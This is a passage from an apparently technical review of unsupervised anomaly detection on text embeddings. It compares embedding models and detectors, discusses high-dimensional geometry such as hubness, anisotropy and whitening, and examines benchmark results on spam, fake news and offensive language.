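The newest models in the August 2026 revision of Text-ADBench are from 2024. Ganguly and colleagues use the newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers and would take much less compute to run than the LLaMA models. But they applied their detectors only to this model, and none of the three main benchmarks includes it, so readers can't tell from these results whether it is better than older models for this task.

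*Textual anomaly detection* (Soustas and Edwards, 2026) tested unsupervised methods for finding malicious online content. Large language models combined with a method that looks for curved surfaces in the data significantly outperformed BERT pipelines in areas that require specialist knowledge. For fast-changing subjects such as politics and sport, the paper recommends FATE, which still needs a few labelled anomalies to learn from.

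In *Learning with Few*, Maia and Costa (2025) compared three multilingual embedding models with three made for Portuguese. They used three Portuguese collections covering news topics, hate speech and tweet sentiment, and fixed the share of anomalies at 5%. Among the unsupervised detectors, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of model (p = 0.39).

This doesn't establish that the two kinds of model are equally good. Maia and Costa pooled the scores from different collections and detectors, then used a test that ignores which scores belong together. Suppose a Portuguese model scored 0.82, 0.62 and 0.55 on three collections and a multilingual one scored 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. The Portuguese model would lead by 0.02 on every collection, but the test would miss this because scores differ much more between collections. Comparing the models on the same collection with the same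 detector would be a more sensitive test. Maia and Costa paired scores this way when they tested whether labelled anomalies help, and found a significant improvement on every collection.

They also did not test a reference set that mixes languages, like the shop's. A multilingual model should place a Portuguese refund request near English ones, so the English messages could help the detector score it as normal. If the model instead separates texts mainly by language, Portuguese customers' messages will still trigger false alarms. The shop can check this without anomaly labels by translating a few hundred ordinary messages and comparing the translations' scores with the originals'.

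The best choice of multilingual model may depend on which kinds of change a detector must catch. A related study, *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), tested five models on correct and faulty translations between English and Greek. BGE-M3 distinguished them most accurately (89.3%) and Multilingual E5 least accurately (81.4%). Multilingual MPNet had by far the largest average difference in similarity when a name was wrong, but LaBSE responded most to errors in tense and in linking words such as "however". None of the five responded much to wrong pronouns. These tests compare each translation with its original, so they don't measure anomaly detection directly, but a detector can't flag a change that barely alters the embedding.

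## Why the embedding model changes which detector works

The same anomalies can be easy for a detector to find with one embedding model and hard with another. On SMS spam in Text-ADBench, ECOD did far better with LLaMA-2 than with text-embedding-3-large, while LOF did slightly better with text-embedding-3-large. Detectors rely on different features of the embeddings, such as distance from the centre or differences in local density, and embedding models differ in these features. Several known geometric problems could matter here, but researchers have tested most of the remedies on images or on tasks other than anomaly detection.

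### Distances that become alike

In a space with many dimensions, a text's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. Suppose every coordinate varies independently with standard deviation σ. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, gives the expected squared distance between two points as 2dσ², where d is the number of coordinates. The average distance therefore grows with √d, while its spread hardly changes. With σ = 1:

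| Coordinates | Average distance | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 768 | 39.2 | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.3% |

Angiulli proves that the scores of distance-based detectors, such as kNN, and density-based detectors, such as LOF, also become alike, in that their spread shrinks relative to their average. This doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. Adding 1,000 to every anomaly score would also make the scores almost equal relative to their size, but their order and the AUROC would stay the same. With 3,072 coordinates, a text 3 units farther away than average is only 4% farther, but that is a difference of three standard deviations.

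Extra coordinates make detection harder when they add noise without revealing the anomaly. An anomaly that differs by 5 on a single coordinate adds 25 to its squared distance from the centre. Among normal texts, that squared distance has a standard deviation of 4 with eight coordinates and 78 with 3,072, so the anomaly stands out with eight coordinates but not with 3,072. If the anomaly instead differs slightly on every coordinate, more coordinates make it easier to detect.

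Real embeddings also effectively vary in fewer independent directions than they have coordinates, because the coordinates are correlated. Durrant and Kabán's *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful* examines when distances stay informative in data where hidden factors drive many coordinates at once. Ahnouch and Elaachak's *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) estimates that an image model with 768-coordinate embeddings effectively uses about 95 directions. If texts varied equally in 95 independent directions, the ratio in the table would be about 7%, however many coordinates each embedding had.

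Angiulli also proposes a detector that avoids the problem. It scores a point by how long every point's list of nearest neighbours must be before a chosen share of the lists include the point being scored. For an outlier, the lists must be very long. Angiulli proves that these scores keep their spread in any number of dimensions, except for data too even to contain outliers. None of the three main text benchmarks includes this detector.

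### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

The vectors of many language models point in roughly the same direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between 2,000 randomly chosen vectors from each of seven models. The average was 0.192 for GloVe, 0.386 for a version of BERT with contrastive training, and 0.997 for GPT-2.

Centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, which removes the shared direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is 2 both before and after centring.

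A narrow cone is therefore less of a problem for detectors than you might expect from these similarities. Centring can't change the results of kNN or LOF with Euclidean distance, and Mahalanobis distance and PCA already subtract the average. When all embeddings have length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order, so the cone doesn't affect cosine rankings either.

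Embeddings that lie very close together can hurt detectors with a fixed distance scale, such as the one-class SVM and kernel density estimation. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.997 have a squared distance of only 0.006, so with the usual small γ the kernel gives nearly all pairs almost the same value. Setting γ according to the typical distance between reference texts fixes this without changing the embeddings.

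Centring the embeddings and then scaling them to length 1 changes the ranking, sometimes for the worse. If the mean embedding is (10, 0), centring turns (10, 0.1) and (10, 5) into (0, 0.1) and (0, 5). Scaling then turns both into (0, 1), so an extreme text ends up with the same embedding as one that was almost average.

### Coordinates with very large values

In some embeddings, a few coordinates lie far from zero and vary much more than the rest. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) describes earlier work on these "rogue dimensions", which can determine whether two embeddings count as similar even though they have little effect on the model's output.

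Suppose one coordinate of a 768-dimensional embedding has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate contributes 2 × 900 = 1,800 to the expected squared distance between two texts, and the others together contribute 2 × 767 = 1,534. More than half of the squared distance kNN relies on therefore comes from one coordinate. LOF and the one-class SVM have the same weakness, and much of an autoencoder's training will go toward reconstructing that coordinate.

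ECOD and isolation forests avoid this problem because they examine each coordinate separately and ignore its scale. For the other detectors, the obvious remedy is to standardise the coordinates. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) also considers setting individual coordinates to zero. That would be risky for anomaly detection, because a coordinate that doesn't help compare ordinary sentences could still be needed to detect an unusual text.

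### Texts that are neighbours of everything

A hub is a text that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. If we list the k nearest neighbours of each of n texts, the lists have nk entries in total, so a text appears in k lists on average. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed that in high dimensions a few texts make up a large share of the entries and many texts appear in no list.

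Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where texts are closer to other texts on average. The expected squared distance from a randomly chosen text to a text x is V + ‖x − μ‖², where μ is the average embedding and V is the average squared distance of all texts from μ. If V is 1, this expected squared distance is 1 for a text at the centre and 2 for a text one unit from it. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) notes that the advantage of central texts grows with the number of dimensions.

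The effect is worst for detectors that score a text by how few nearest-neighbour lists it appears in, because many normal texts appear in none. It should also affect kNN, which will tend to score anomalies near the centre too low and normal texts at the edge too high. In *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), the Gaussian kernel, the usual choice for one-class SVMs, also produced hubs, while a kernel based on splitting the space produced far fewer.

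Nielsen and Hansen measured hubs in sentence embeddings by counting how many nearest-neighbor lists each text appears in and calculating the skewness of those counts. Higher skewness means that a few texts appear in far more lists than the rest. For four widely used pretrained models, the skewness was 6.6 to 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups but only 1.8 to 1.9 on AG News.

Blank texts may explain much of that difference. 20 Newsgroups contained 268 texts that were empty or held only spaces. In one analysis, ten of these each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists, while 252 appeared in none. An embedding model probably gives all blank texts the same vector, so each has hundreds of neighbours at distance zero, and the software may pick the same ten every time. Deleting blank and duplicate texts would be a sensible first step.

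The best remedy in the study reshapes every coordinate to follow a normal distribution, scales the embeddings to length 1, and then treats two texts as close only if each is among the other's nearer neighbours. On 20 Newsgroups, it reduced the skewness to about 2 and the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7% to 9%. It brought no clear gain on AG News, which had little skewness to begin with. On artificial data with normally distributed coordinates, scaling to length 1 alone lowered the skewness from 11.6 to 0.4 in the highest dimension tested. Scaling works because it puts every text at about the same distance from the centre. However, that distance can reveal an anomaly, and these experiments measured classification, not anomaly detection.

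### Whitening and length normalisation

Whitening transforms the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It maps each embedding x to w = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the same average and covariance matrix as in Mahalanobis distance. The length of w equals the Mahalanobis distance of x.

Suppose the embeddings of normal texts have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A text 0.5 from the average in the second direction is five standard deviations away, but this adds little to its Euclidean distance compared with ordinary variation in the first direction. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so the text stands out.

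Simple algebra shows which preparation steps can affect which detectors:

| Step | kNN and LOF, Euclidean | Mahalanobis | ECOD and isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Standardising each coordinate | Can change ranking | No effect | No effect |
| Whitening | Can change ranking | No effect | Can change ranking |
| Scaling to length 1 | Can change ranking | Can change ranking | Can change ranking |

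The Mahalanobis column assumes that the builder adds no constant to the variances. Scaling to length 1 has no effect if the embeddings already have that length.

Ahnouch and Elaachak tested some of these choices on out-of-distribution images. They used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and treated either photographs of everyday scenes or small pictures from CIFAR-100 as normal. The reference set had 2,500 images, and each AUROC is an average over five collections of unfamiliar images.

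| Score | CLIP, scenes | CLIP, CIFAR-100 | DINOv2, scenes | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| Low-variance directions only | 0.896 | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.916 |
| High-variance directions only | 0.414 | 0.801 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Mahalanobis after scaling to length 1 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.954 |
| kNN with cosine distance | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.939 |

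Nearly all of the useful signal was in directions where normal images hardly vary. In a larger CLIP model, the 95 main directions carried 66% of the squared length of the raw embeddings. Whitening makes every direction count equally, so the share of those 95 fell to 12% (95/768). This explains how Mahalanobis distance can find anomalies that ordinary distance misses. Mahalanobis distance beat kNN in three of the four settings, but the test didn't include kNN on whitened embeddings, so the advantage may come from whitening or from measuring distance to a single centre.

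Scaling embeddings to length 1 raised AUROC by 0.047 in one setting, lowered it by 0.042 in another and made little difference in the other two. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) likewise found that no detector did consistently well across image models, and that results depended on how the variation in each model's embeddings was spread across directions.

Whitening can make detection worse when the reference set contains anomalies. If normal texts have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and 3% of the reference set consists of scams shifted by 10 in that direction, the scams raise the overall standard deviation to about 2. Whitening then shrinks their distance from the average from 10 to about 5. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports this effect on bird photographs, where the anomalies were 15 birds of other kinds among sparrows. Its detector's AUROC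 fell from 0.980 without whitening to 0.882 with whitening based on the contaminated data.

There is less evidence on text. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening spread LLaMA-2's embeddings almost equally in all directions but did not necessarily improve results on language tasks. None of the three main text benchmarks compares the same detectors with and without whitening, so the image results are only a reason to try whitening on text. The shop should not whiten an unchecked archive.

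### Whether more dimensions explain the gains

Li and colleagues attribute part of the success of OpenAI's embeddings to their greater length, but extra dimensions help only if they contain extra information. Adding 2,304 zeros to every BERT embedding would make it as long as OpenAI's without changing the distances between embeddings.

To test this, Li and colleagues used PCA to reduce the OpenAI embeddings to 768 dimensions, then ran LUNAR and LOF on two datasets. The last column gives the total running time per text.

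| Dataset and detector | Embedding | AUROC | AUPRC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LUNAR | OpenAI, 3,072 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.377 |
| | OpenAI, 768 | 0.890 | 0.546 | 0.409 |
| | BERT, 768 | 0.790 | 0.325 | 0.081 |
| AG News, LOF | OpenAI, 3,072 | 0.896 | 0.575 | 0.314 |
| | OpenAI, 768 | 0.798 | 0.321 | 0.435 |
| | BERT, 768 | 0.771 | 0.304 | 0.076 |
| Film reviews, LUNAR | OpenAI, 3,072 | 0.664 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
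| | OpenAI, 768 | 0.681 | 0.249 | 0.409 |
| | BERT, 768 | 0.467 | 0.152 | 0.071 |
| Film reviews, LOF | OpenAI, 3,072 | 0.652 | 0.242 | 0.314 |
| | OpenAI, 768 | 0.624 | 0.226 | 0.384 |
| | BERT, 768 | 0.498 | 0.166 | 0.068 |

The number of dimensions explains little of LUNAR's gain. On AG News, OpenAI's embeddings keep 85% of their lead over BERT when shortened, and the loss of 0.017 is about as large as the difference between the benchmark's two runs with the full embeddings. On film reviews, shortening the embeddings slightly raises LUNAR's score, and LOF keeps 82% of the lead.

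LOF on AG News is the exception, keeping only 22% of the lead. This is surprising, since PCA drops the directions with the least variation, which normally contribute little to Euclidean distance. One possible cause is that the software standardised the 768 new coordinates. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, so standardising them amounts to whitening, which could completely change LOF's neighbours. Another possible cause is that the dropped directions contained fine local differences that LOF relies on. Rerunning LOF without rescaling would help distinguish between these explanations.

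LOF unexpectedly slowed down on AG News when PCA shortened the embeddings, even though each distance then took a quarter of the work. The time spent on LOF itself rose from 0.075 to 0.183 seconds per text, compared with only 0.014 seconds for BERT embeddings of the same length. Li and colleagues explain that PCA packs the embeddings more densely and so complicates the decision boundaries. But comparing two lists of 768 numbers takes the same arithmetic whichever model produced them, so differences in number format, search method or load on the machine seem more likely.

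Creating the embeddings takes most of the time. On AG News, this took about 0.25 seconds per text with OpenAI and 0.06 with BERT, while PCA took 0.007. Shortening the embeddings would save the shop storage, but these figures are no reason to expect faster alarms.

In Text-ADBench, contrastive training greatly changed models' results without changing the length of their embeddings. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that what a model has learned to represent matters more than the length of its embeddings.

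### Larger models and the gap between detectors

If a better model makes anomalies stand out more, the choice of detector might matter less. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests this idea in 59 combinations of model and task, eight of which involve text. It compares two very different detectors on the same embeddings, using unlabelled normal data and no fine-tuning.

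The first is Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, with a small constant added to the variances. The second, ReSCOPED, examines the area around each embedding. It adds noise to the reference embeddings and trains a small network of about 8 million parameters to estimate s(z), the direction in which normal embeddings become more common most quickly. It then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply that direction changes around z. The anomaly score is higher the rarer the value of T is among the reference texts.

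If the embeddings followed a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) would be −z and κ would be d, so T would be ‖z‖²/d. Typical texts would have a T close to 1, and a text exactly at the centre would have a T of 0. ReSCOPED flags that central text because almost no normal texts lie at the centre in high dimensions, whereas Mahalanobis distance gives it the lowest anomaly score.

The text experiments used BERT and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of text generators, and averaged each model's token vectors. One task was to find the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. The other treated sentences from film reviews as normal and texts from other collections as unfamiliar.

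| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | Film reviews, Mahalanobis | Film reviews, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With BERT, which detector works better depends on the dataset. With the largest Qwen3 model, the two detectors perform practically equally on both datasets. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow.

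For text, the evidence for this trend comes almost entirely from the film reviews, because on CLINC150 the two detectors were already level when using the smallest Qwen3 model. On film reviews, the gap closed because ReSCOPED improved, while Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse with every Qwen3 model than with BERT. The larger Qwen3 models also produce embeddings with more dimensions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the number of dimensions.

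The image results support this better. With ImageNet photographs as normal and two difficult collections as unfamiliar, the average gap between the two detectors fell from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 model to 0.037 with the middle one and 0.005 with the largest. Neither detector scored close to perfect, so the gap didn't shrink just because the task was too easy.

Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that two detectors can't represent all the others. On AG News in NLP-ADBench, the choice of detector mattered more with the stronger OpenAI embeddings than with BERT's. Several good detectors may perform almost equally well with a strong embedding model, but a detector poorly suited to the embeddings still performs badly.

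A newer model can also help a lot without labels. On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance with the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.903, against 0.821 for the best method that fine-tuned BERT. On film reviews, however, fine-tuned BERT stayed ahead, at 0.981 to 0.951. If a company already runs Qwen3, either detector can reuse vectors the model computes while processing a prompt. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds on a single graphics card.

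### What a single vector discards

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. The usual embedding keeps only the last layer's token vectors and combines them into one. A detector that uses this embedding can't recover information lost in either step.

Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) examined the first loss in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers and tested them on more than 180 pairs of normal and unfamiliar text collections in four languages. The last layer was rarely the best for detection, and the best layer varied from task to task.

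An operator without labelled anomalies can't pick the best layer, so Darrin and colleagues combined them all. They score a text separately at each layer, and a second detector compares the resulting list of scores with the lists from the reference texts. With cosine similarity as the score at each layer, the last layer alone reached an average AUROC of 0.92. The best combination reached 0.99 and cut the false positive rate at 95% recall from 22% to 2%.

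Results depend heavily on how the layers are combined. With Mahalanobis distance as the first score, the last layer alone reached 0.92, a simple average over all layers 0.74, and an isolation forest applied to the lists 0.94. With cosine similarity, each reference text should also be excluded from its own neighbour search, because it would otherwise match itself perfectly at every layer and the reference lists would contain no useful information.

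These results may not carry over to embedding models used without further training. Fine-tuning changes the last layers most directly, and may make them discard information that the classifier doesn't need. A model trained to produce good embeddings at its last layer could discard less of this information. The three main text benchmarks don't test this.

Averaging the tokens can hide an anomaly completely. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which every text has two tokens with two coordinates each. A normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an anomaly has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can tell the texts apart.

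Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, each token z gets a weight proportional to e^(β w·z), where β controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a normal text, w·z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. In an anomaly, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the average is also 0. The squared difference between the two averages is about 3.7. With β = 0, the weights are equal and the difference disappears, as it does with the plain average.

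AP-OOD learns many such directions from normal texts alone, choosing those in which each text's weighted average stays close to that of the whole reference set. A penalty prevents the directions from shrinking to zero. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between a text's average and the reference set's average in each direction. With β = 0 and as many directions as coordinates, this score is the same as Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens.

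Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles and one that translates English into French. In the results below, all the detectors use token vectors from the part of the model that processes the input. "Undetected" is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal texts.

| Detector | Summarisation, AUROC | Undetected | Translation, AUROC | Undetected |
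|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| kNN, averaged tokens | 0.804 | 60.6% | 0.710 | 80.3% |
| Deep SVDD, averaged tokens | 0.916 | 27.8% | 0.697 | 83.1% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.748 | 75.3% |

The largest gain is on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which closely resemble the BBC articles in subject. Deep SVDD missed 74.2% of them, while AP-OOD missed 12.9%. A few words, such as the news outlet's name, may be enough to identify these articles, and averaging over a long article would hide those words. For translation, even AP-OOD missed three quarters of the unfamiliar texts. Using vectors from the part of the model that generates the translation lowered this to 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best existing method.

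The two-token example proves that averaging can destroy the signal, and the summarisation results are consistent with that happening in real text. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. AP-OOD also learns its directions by training, while kNN and Mahalanobis distance don't, so part of its gain may come from the training.

In the same experiments, the ranking of ordinary detectors changed even though the model and articles stayed the same. Mahalanobis distance beat kNN by 0.884 to 0.804 on averaged vectors from the summariser's input side, but kNN won by 0.885 to 0.860 on averaged vectors from its output side. The output vectors represent the summary the model wrote rather than the article itself.

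Detectors that use tokens or layers need the model's internal vectors. If a commercial service returns only one embedding per text, the shop would have to run an open model itself. Training on tokens also takes more storage. With 1,024 numbers per token and four bytes per number, 10,000 messages of 100 tokens each need about 4.1 gigabytes, compared with 41 megabytes for one vector per message. After training, AP-OOD needs only its learned directions and one reference value for each, and scoring a text takes much less time than running the language model.

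## Anomalies that embeddings miss, and the alternatives

Some anomalies barely change a text's embedding, and changing the detector can't fix that. Embeddings tend to group texts by subject, so among ordinary refund requests, a report of a fire is easier to detect than a refund request that contains an insult. End-to-end methods and prompted language models work from the words themselves and catch some of the anomalies that embeddings miss.

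### What makes a text unusual

| What is unusual | In the shop's inbox | In the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A report of a fire | Food stories among other news |
| Style | A refund request in legal prose | One novelist's writing among another's |
| Wording | A scam with odd spellings and links | Spam |
| Sentiment | A furious message about a late parcel | Negative reviews among positive ones |
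| Offensiveness | A refund request that insults the staff | Hate speech among other tweets |
| Falsehood | A refund claim for a parcel that did arrive | Fake news |

These kinds of anomaly overlap, since a scam usually differs from normal mail in topic as well as wording. Falsehood is the hardest to detect from the text alone. If a customer copies a genuine refund claim word for word, only the delivery records can show that the copy is false.

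*AD-NLP* (Bejan, Manolache and Popescu, 2023) sorted anomalies by linguistic type before the three main benchmarks appeared. Semantic anomalies differ from normal text in subject, stylistic ones in manner of expression, and syntactic ones in the arrangement of words. Pragmatic anomalies contain metaphors or other figures of speech. The topic and style tests treated each class in turn as normal and all the others as anomalies. The one-class SVM used older word vectors, similar to GloVe's.

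| Type | Test | One-class SVM | CVDD | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | AG News | 0.849 | 0.699 | 0.900 |
| Semantic | 20 Newsgroups | 0.713 | 0.556 | 0.832 |
| Semantic | Book categories | 0.680 | 0.646 | 0.774 |
| Stylistic | Authors | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.552 |
| Stylistic | Song genres, from lyrics | 0.511 | 0.501 | 0.580 |
| Pragmatic | Metaphor | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.511 |
| Syntactic | Ungrammatical sentences | 0.492 | 0.533 | 0.572 |

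Bejan and colleagues conclude that differences in subject or style are easier to detect than differences that depend only partly on the text. A song's genre, for example, also depends on its melody and rhythm.

The evidence on style is weaker than this suggests, because the "authors" include Charles Darwin and the CIA, who also write about different subjects than the novelists do. DATE scored 0.998 and 1.000 with these two as the normal class. With Arthur Conan Doyle as the normal class, no method scored above 0.554.

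The metaphor scores may partly reflect sentence length, because a sentence counts as anomalous if it contains any metaphor, and longer sentences are more likely to contain one. If one word in ten were metaphorical, about 41% of five-word sentences would contain a metaphor, compared with 93% of 25-word sentences. A detector that responded only to length could do well.

Newer embeddings have made differences in subject much easier to detect, at least when the normal texts are all of one kind. Xiao and Fan report that kNN, with the best embedding for each task, reaches AUROCs between 0.975 and 0.999 on the five DBpedia tasks. On 20 Newsgroups, where the reference set covers 19 subjects, the best AUROC is 0.746. Differences in sentiment are also still difficult to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.734 on IMDB reviews.

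### Spam, fake news and offensive language

TAD-Bench tests for anomalies of wording, falsehood and offensiveness, and its reference set contains some anomalies. The table counts how many of its 64 pipelines pass each of two AUROC thresholds after tuning. The tuned scores that Cao and colleagues report overstate what an operator without labels could expect.

| Collection | Above 0.8 | Above 0.6 | Best pipeline | Best AUROC |
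|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 45 | 58 | MiniLM with kNN | 0.967 |
| SMS spam | 9 | 35 | ada-002 with INNE | 0.891 |
| False claims about COVID-19 | 35 | 56 | 3-large with kNN | 0.954 |
| LIAR2 | 0 | 50 | ada-002 with kNN | 0.792 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 3 | 3-small with kNN | 0.642 |
| OLID, offensive tweets | 0 | 2 | ada-002 with one-class SVM | 0.647 |

Performance on spam is strong mainly for email, although Cao and colleagues describe it as strong overall. Only nine pipelines exceed 0.8 on SMS spam, where the clustered messages can make each other look normal.

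Two texts illustrate the difference between domains. One is an email advertising painkillers without a prescription. Its words contain repeated letters, and its web addresses are garbled. It lies at the edge of a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, away from most of the data. Misspelled words break into unusual tokens, so even a model that captures little of the message's meaning can give it an unusual vector.

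This may explain why MiniLM does so well on email spam with only 22.7 million parameters. It embedded all 3,578 emails in 3.6 seconds, while text-embedding-3-large took 206 seconds.

The other text, a short tweet that calls the #MeToo movement racist, lies among the normal tweets in the plot. Cao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the tweet is hate speech without the speaker's intent or the rest of the conversation, and a detector that receives only the tweet has neither. The plots are only illustrations, though, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances.

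Missing context can't fully explain the poor results on hate speech. Stella with COPOD has an AUROC of 0.302, while random ranking would give about 0.5, and with 124 anomalies the gap is too large to be chance. The detector therefore tends to score hateful tweets as more typical than ordinary ones, so the embedding does contain some information about them. A classifier trained on labelled tweets might be able to use that information. Maia and Costa's Portuguese tests support this, since labelled anomalies improved hate speech detection there.

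Even the best score on OLID, 0.647, may be luck. With only 21 offensive tweets, the best of 64 scores could easily be that high by chance. OLID comes from the OffensEval project. Ganguly and colleagues detected OffensEval's offensive tweets almost perfectly, but their normal texts were chatbot instructions. In OLID the normal texts are also tweets, so detectors can't rely on a difference in form.

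The two fake news collections differ in a similar way. The true COVID-19 items came from verified news outlets, while the false ones came from tweets, posts and articles. A detector can separate many of them by style, but it might miss a false claim written like an official announcement. Style is less useful in LIAR2, where fact-checkers rated statements of the same general kind. Statements rated "True" form the normal class, and those rated "Pants on Fire" form the anomalous class. The best score of 0.792 may come from differences in subject or from how extreme the claims sound, since the detectors have no facts to check them against.

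### How CVDD, DATE and FATE work

CVDD takes one pretrained vector for each word and computes several weighted averages of these vectors. Each average has its own learned weights, so one might emphasise words about delivery and another words about payment. Each average also has a matching context vector. Training on normal text reduces the cosine distance between each average and its context vector, and a penalty keeps the context vectors from overlapping. The anomaly score is the mean of these distances.

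The context vectors can show what the method has learned. On hip-hop lyrics, Bejan and colleagues found that one context gathered verbs without their final "g", such as "livin", and another gathered Spanish words. However, averaging the distances can make a text that partly fits every context look more normal than one that closely fits a single context. For example, a text with distances of 0.1 and 0.8 from two contexts scores 0.45, while a text with a distance of 0.4 from both gets a lower, more normal score of 0.40.

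Li and colleagues blame CVDD's weak results on its old word vectors and suggest using newer ones. Newer vectors alone may not be enough, because CVDD did much worse with BERT's vectors than with GloVe's in Text-ADBench.

DATE trains its own network from scratch on normal text:

1. It hides some of the words in a text and fills the gaps with substitutes, turning "Where is my parcel?" into "Where is my lantern?", for example.
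2. The network learns to tell which words are substitutes and which pattern of gaps was used.
3. To score a new text, DATE leaves the words unchanged and averages how strongly the network suspects each one of being a substitute.

A word that is rare in normal messages appears in training mostly as a substitute, so the network learns to flag it as a likely substitute. An operator can also use the scores for single words to see why a text was flagged. For example, after training on botany books, DATE marked "ship" and "cars" as suspicious in a text on another subject.

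Averaging makes a few odd words harder to detect in a long text. Suppose two words have a suspicion score of 0.9 and all the others score 0.05. The average is 0.22 in a ten-word message but only 0.059 in a 200-word one, barely above the 0.05 of a normal text.

DATE can also fail badly. With Walter Scott as the normal author, it scored 0.110, while CVDD scored 0.910. Bejan and colleagues write that DATE was best on six of their seven collections, but their table shows five. Their text also gives DATE an average of 0.711, but the table gives 0.674, slightly below the one-class SVM's 0.682. The SVM had an advantage, though, because they searched for its best settings separately for each test.

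The original version of FATE needs a few labelled anomalies. It sets a reference score for normal text, then trains a network to score normal texts close to that reference and labelled anomalies far from it. It also treats each text as a collection of parts, so a text can be anomalous even if only some of its parts are.

Li and colleagues adapted the network to train on normal text alone. Without anomalies to push away from the reference score, the network could meet the rest of its training objective by giving every text that score. The adapted version still scored 0.931 on BBC News and 0.906 on email spam, so it had learned something useful.

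### Why DATE does well on spam

On NLP-ADBench's SMS spam dataset, DATE scores 0.940, compared with 0.719 for LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to short texts and distinctive words, but this explanation fits their figures poorly. They measure distinctive words as the share of a dataset's anomalous text made up of the 20 most characteristic tokens.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Distinctive words | DATE | OpenAI with LUNAR | DATE's lead |
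|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 20 | 0.087 | 0.629 | 0.933 | −0.304 |
| SMS spam | 21 | 0.063 | 0.940 | 0.719 | 0.221 |
| AG News | 40 | 0.040 | 0.812 | 0.923 | −0.111 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 0.023 | 0.609 | 0.945 | −0.336 |
| Email spam | 238 | 0.024 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.035 |
| Film reviews | 290 | 0.026 | 0.519 | 0.647 | −0.129 |
| BBC News | 482 | 0.028 | 0.903 | 0.973 | −0.070 |
| N24News | 1,034 | 0.016 | 0.749 | 0.832 | −0.083 |

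The rank correlation between DATE's lead and the measure of distinctive words is 0.10, and the correlation with shortness is −0.17. Neither is significant, because with eight datasets a correlation would have to reach about 0.74.

A simpler pattern is that DATE leads only on the two spam collections. Spam is often oddly worded throughout, so averaging over a long email doesn't hide the odd wording. This explanation fits how DATE works, but it too rests on only two collections.

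Part of the gap on SMS spam also comes from the embedding. In Text-ADBench, the best pipelines using other embeddings reach about 0.95 on SMS spam, while DATE scores 0.729. DATE's lead in NLP-ADBench therefore does not prove that end-to-end methods detect spam better.

### Asking a language model

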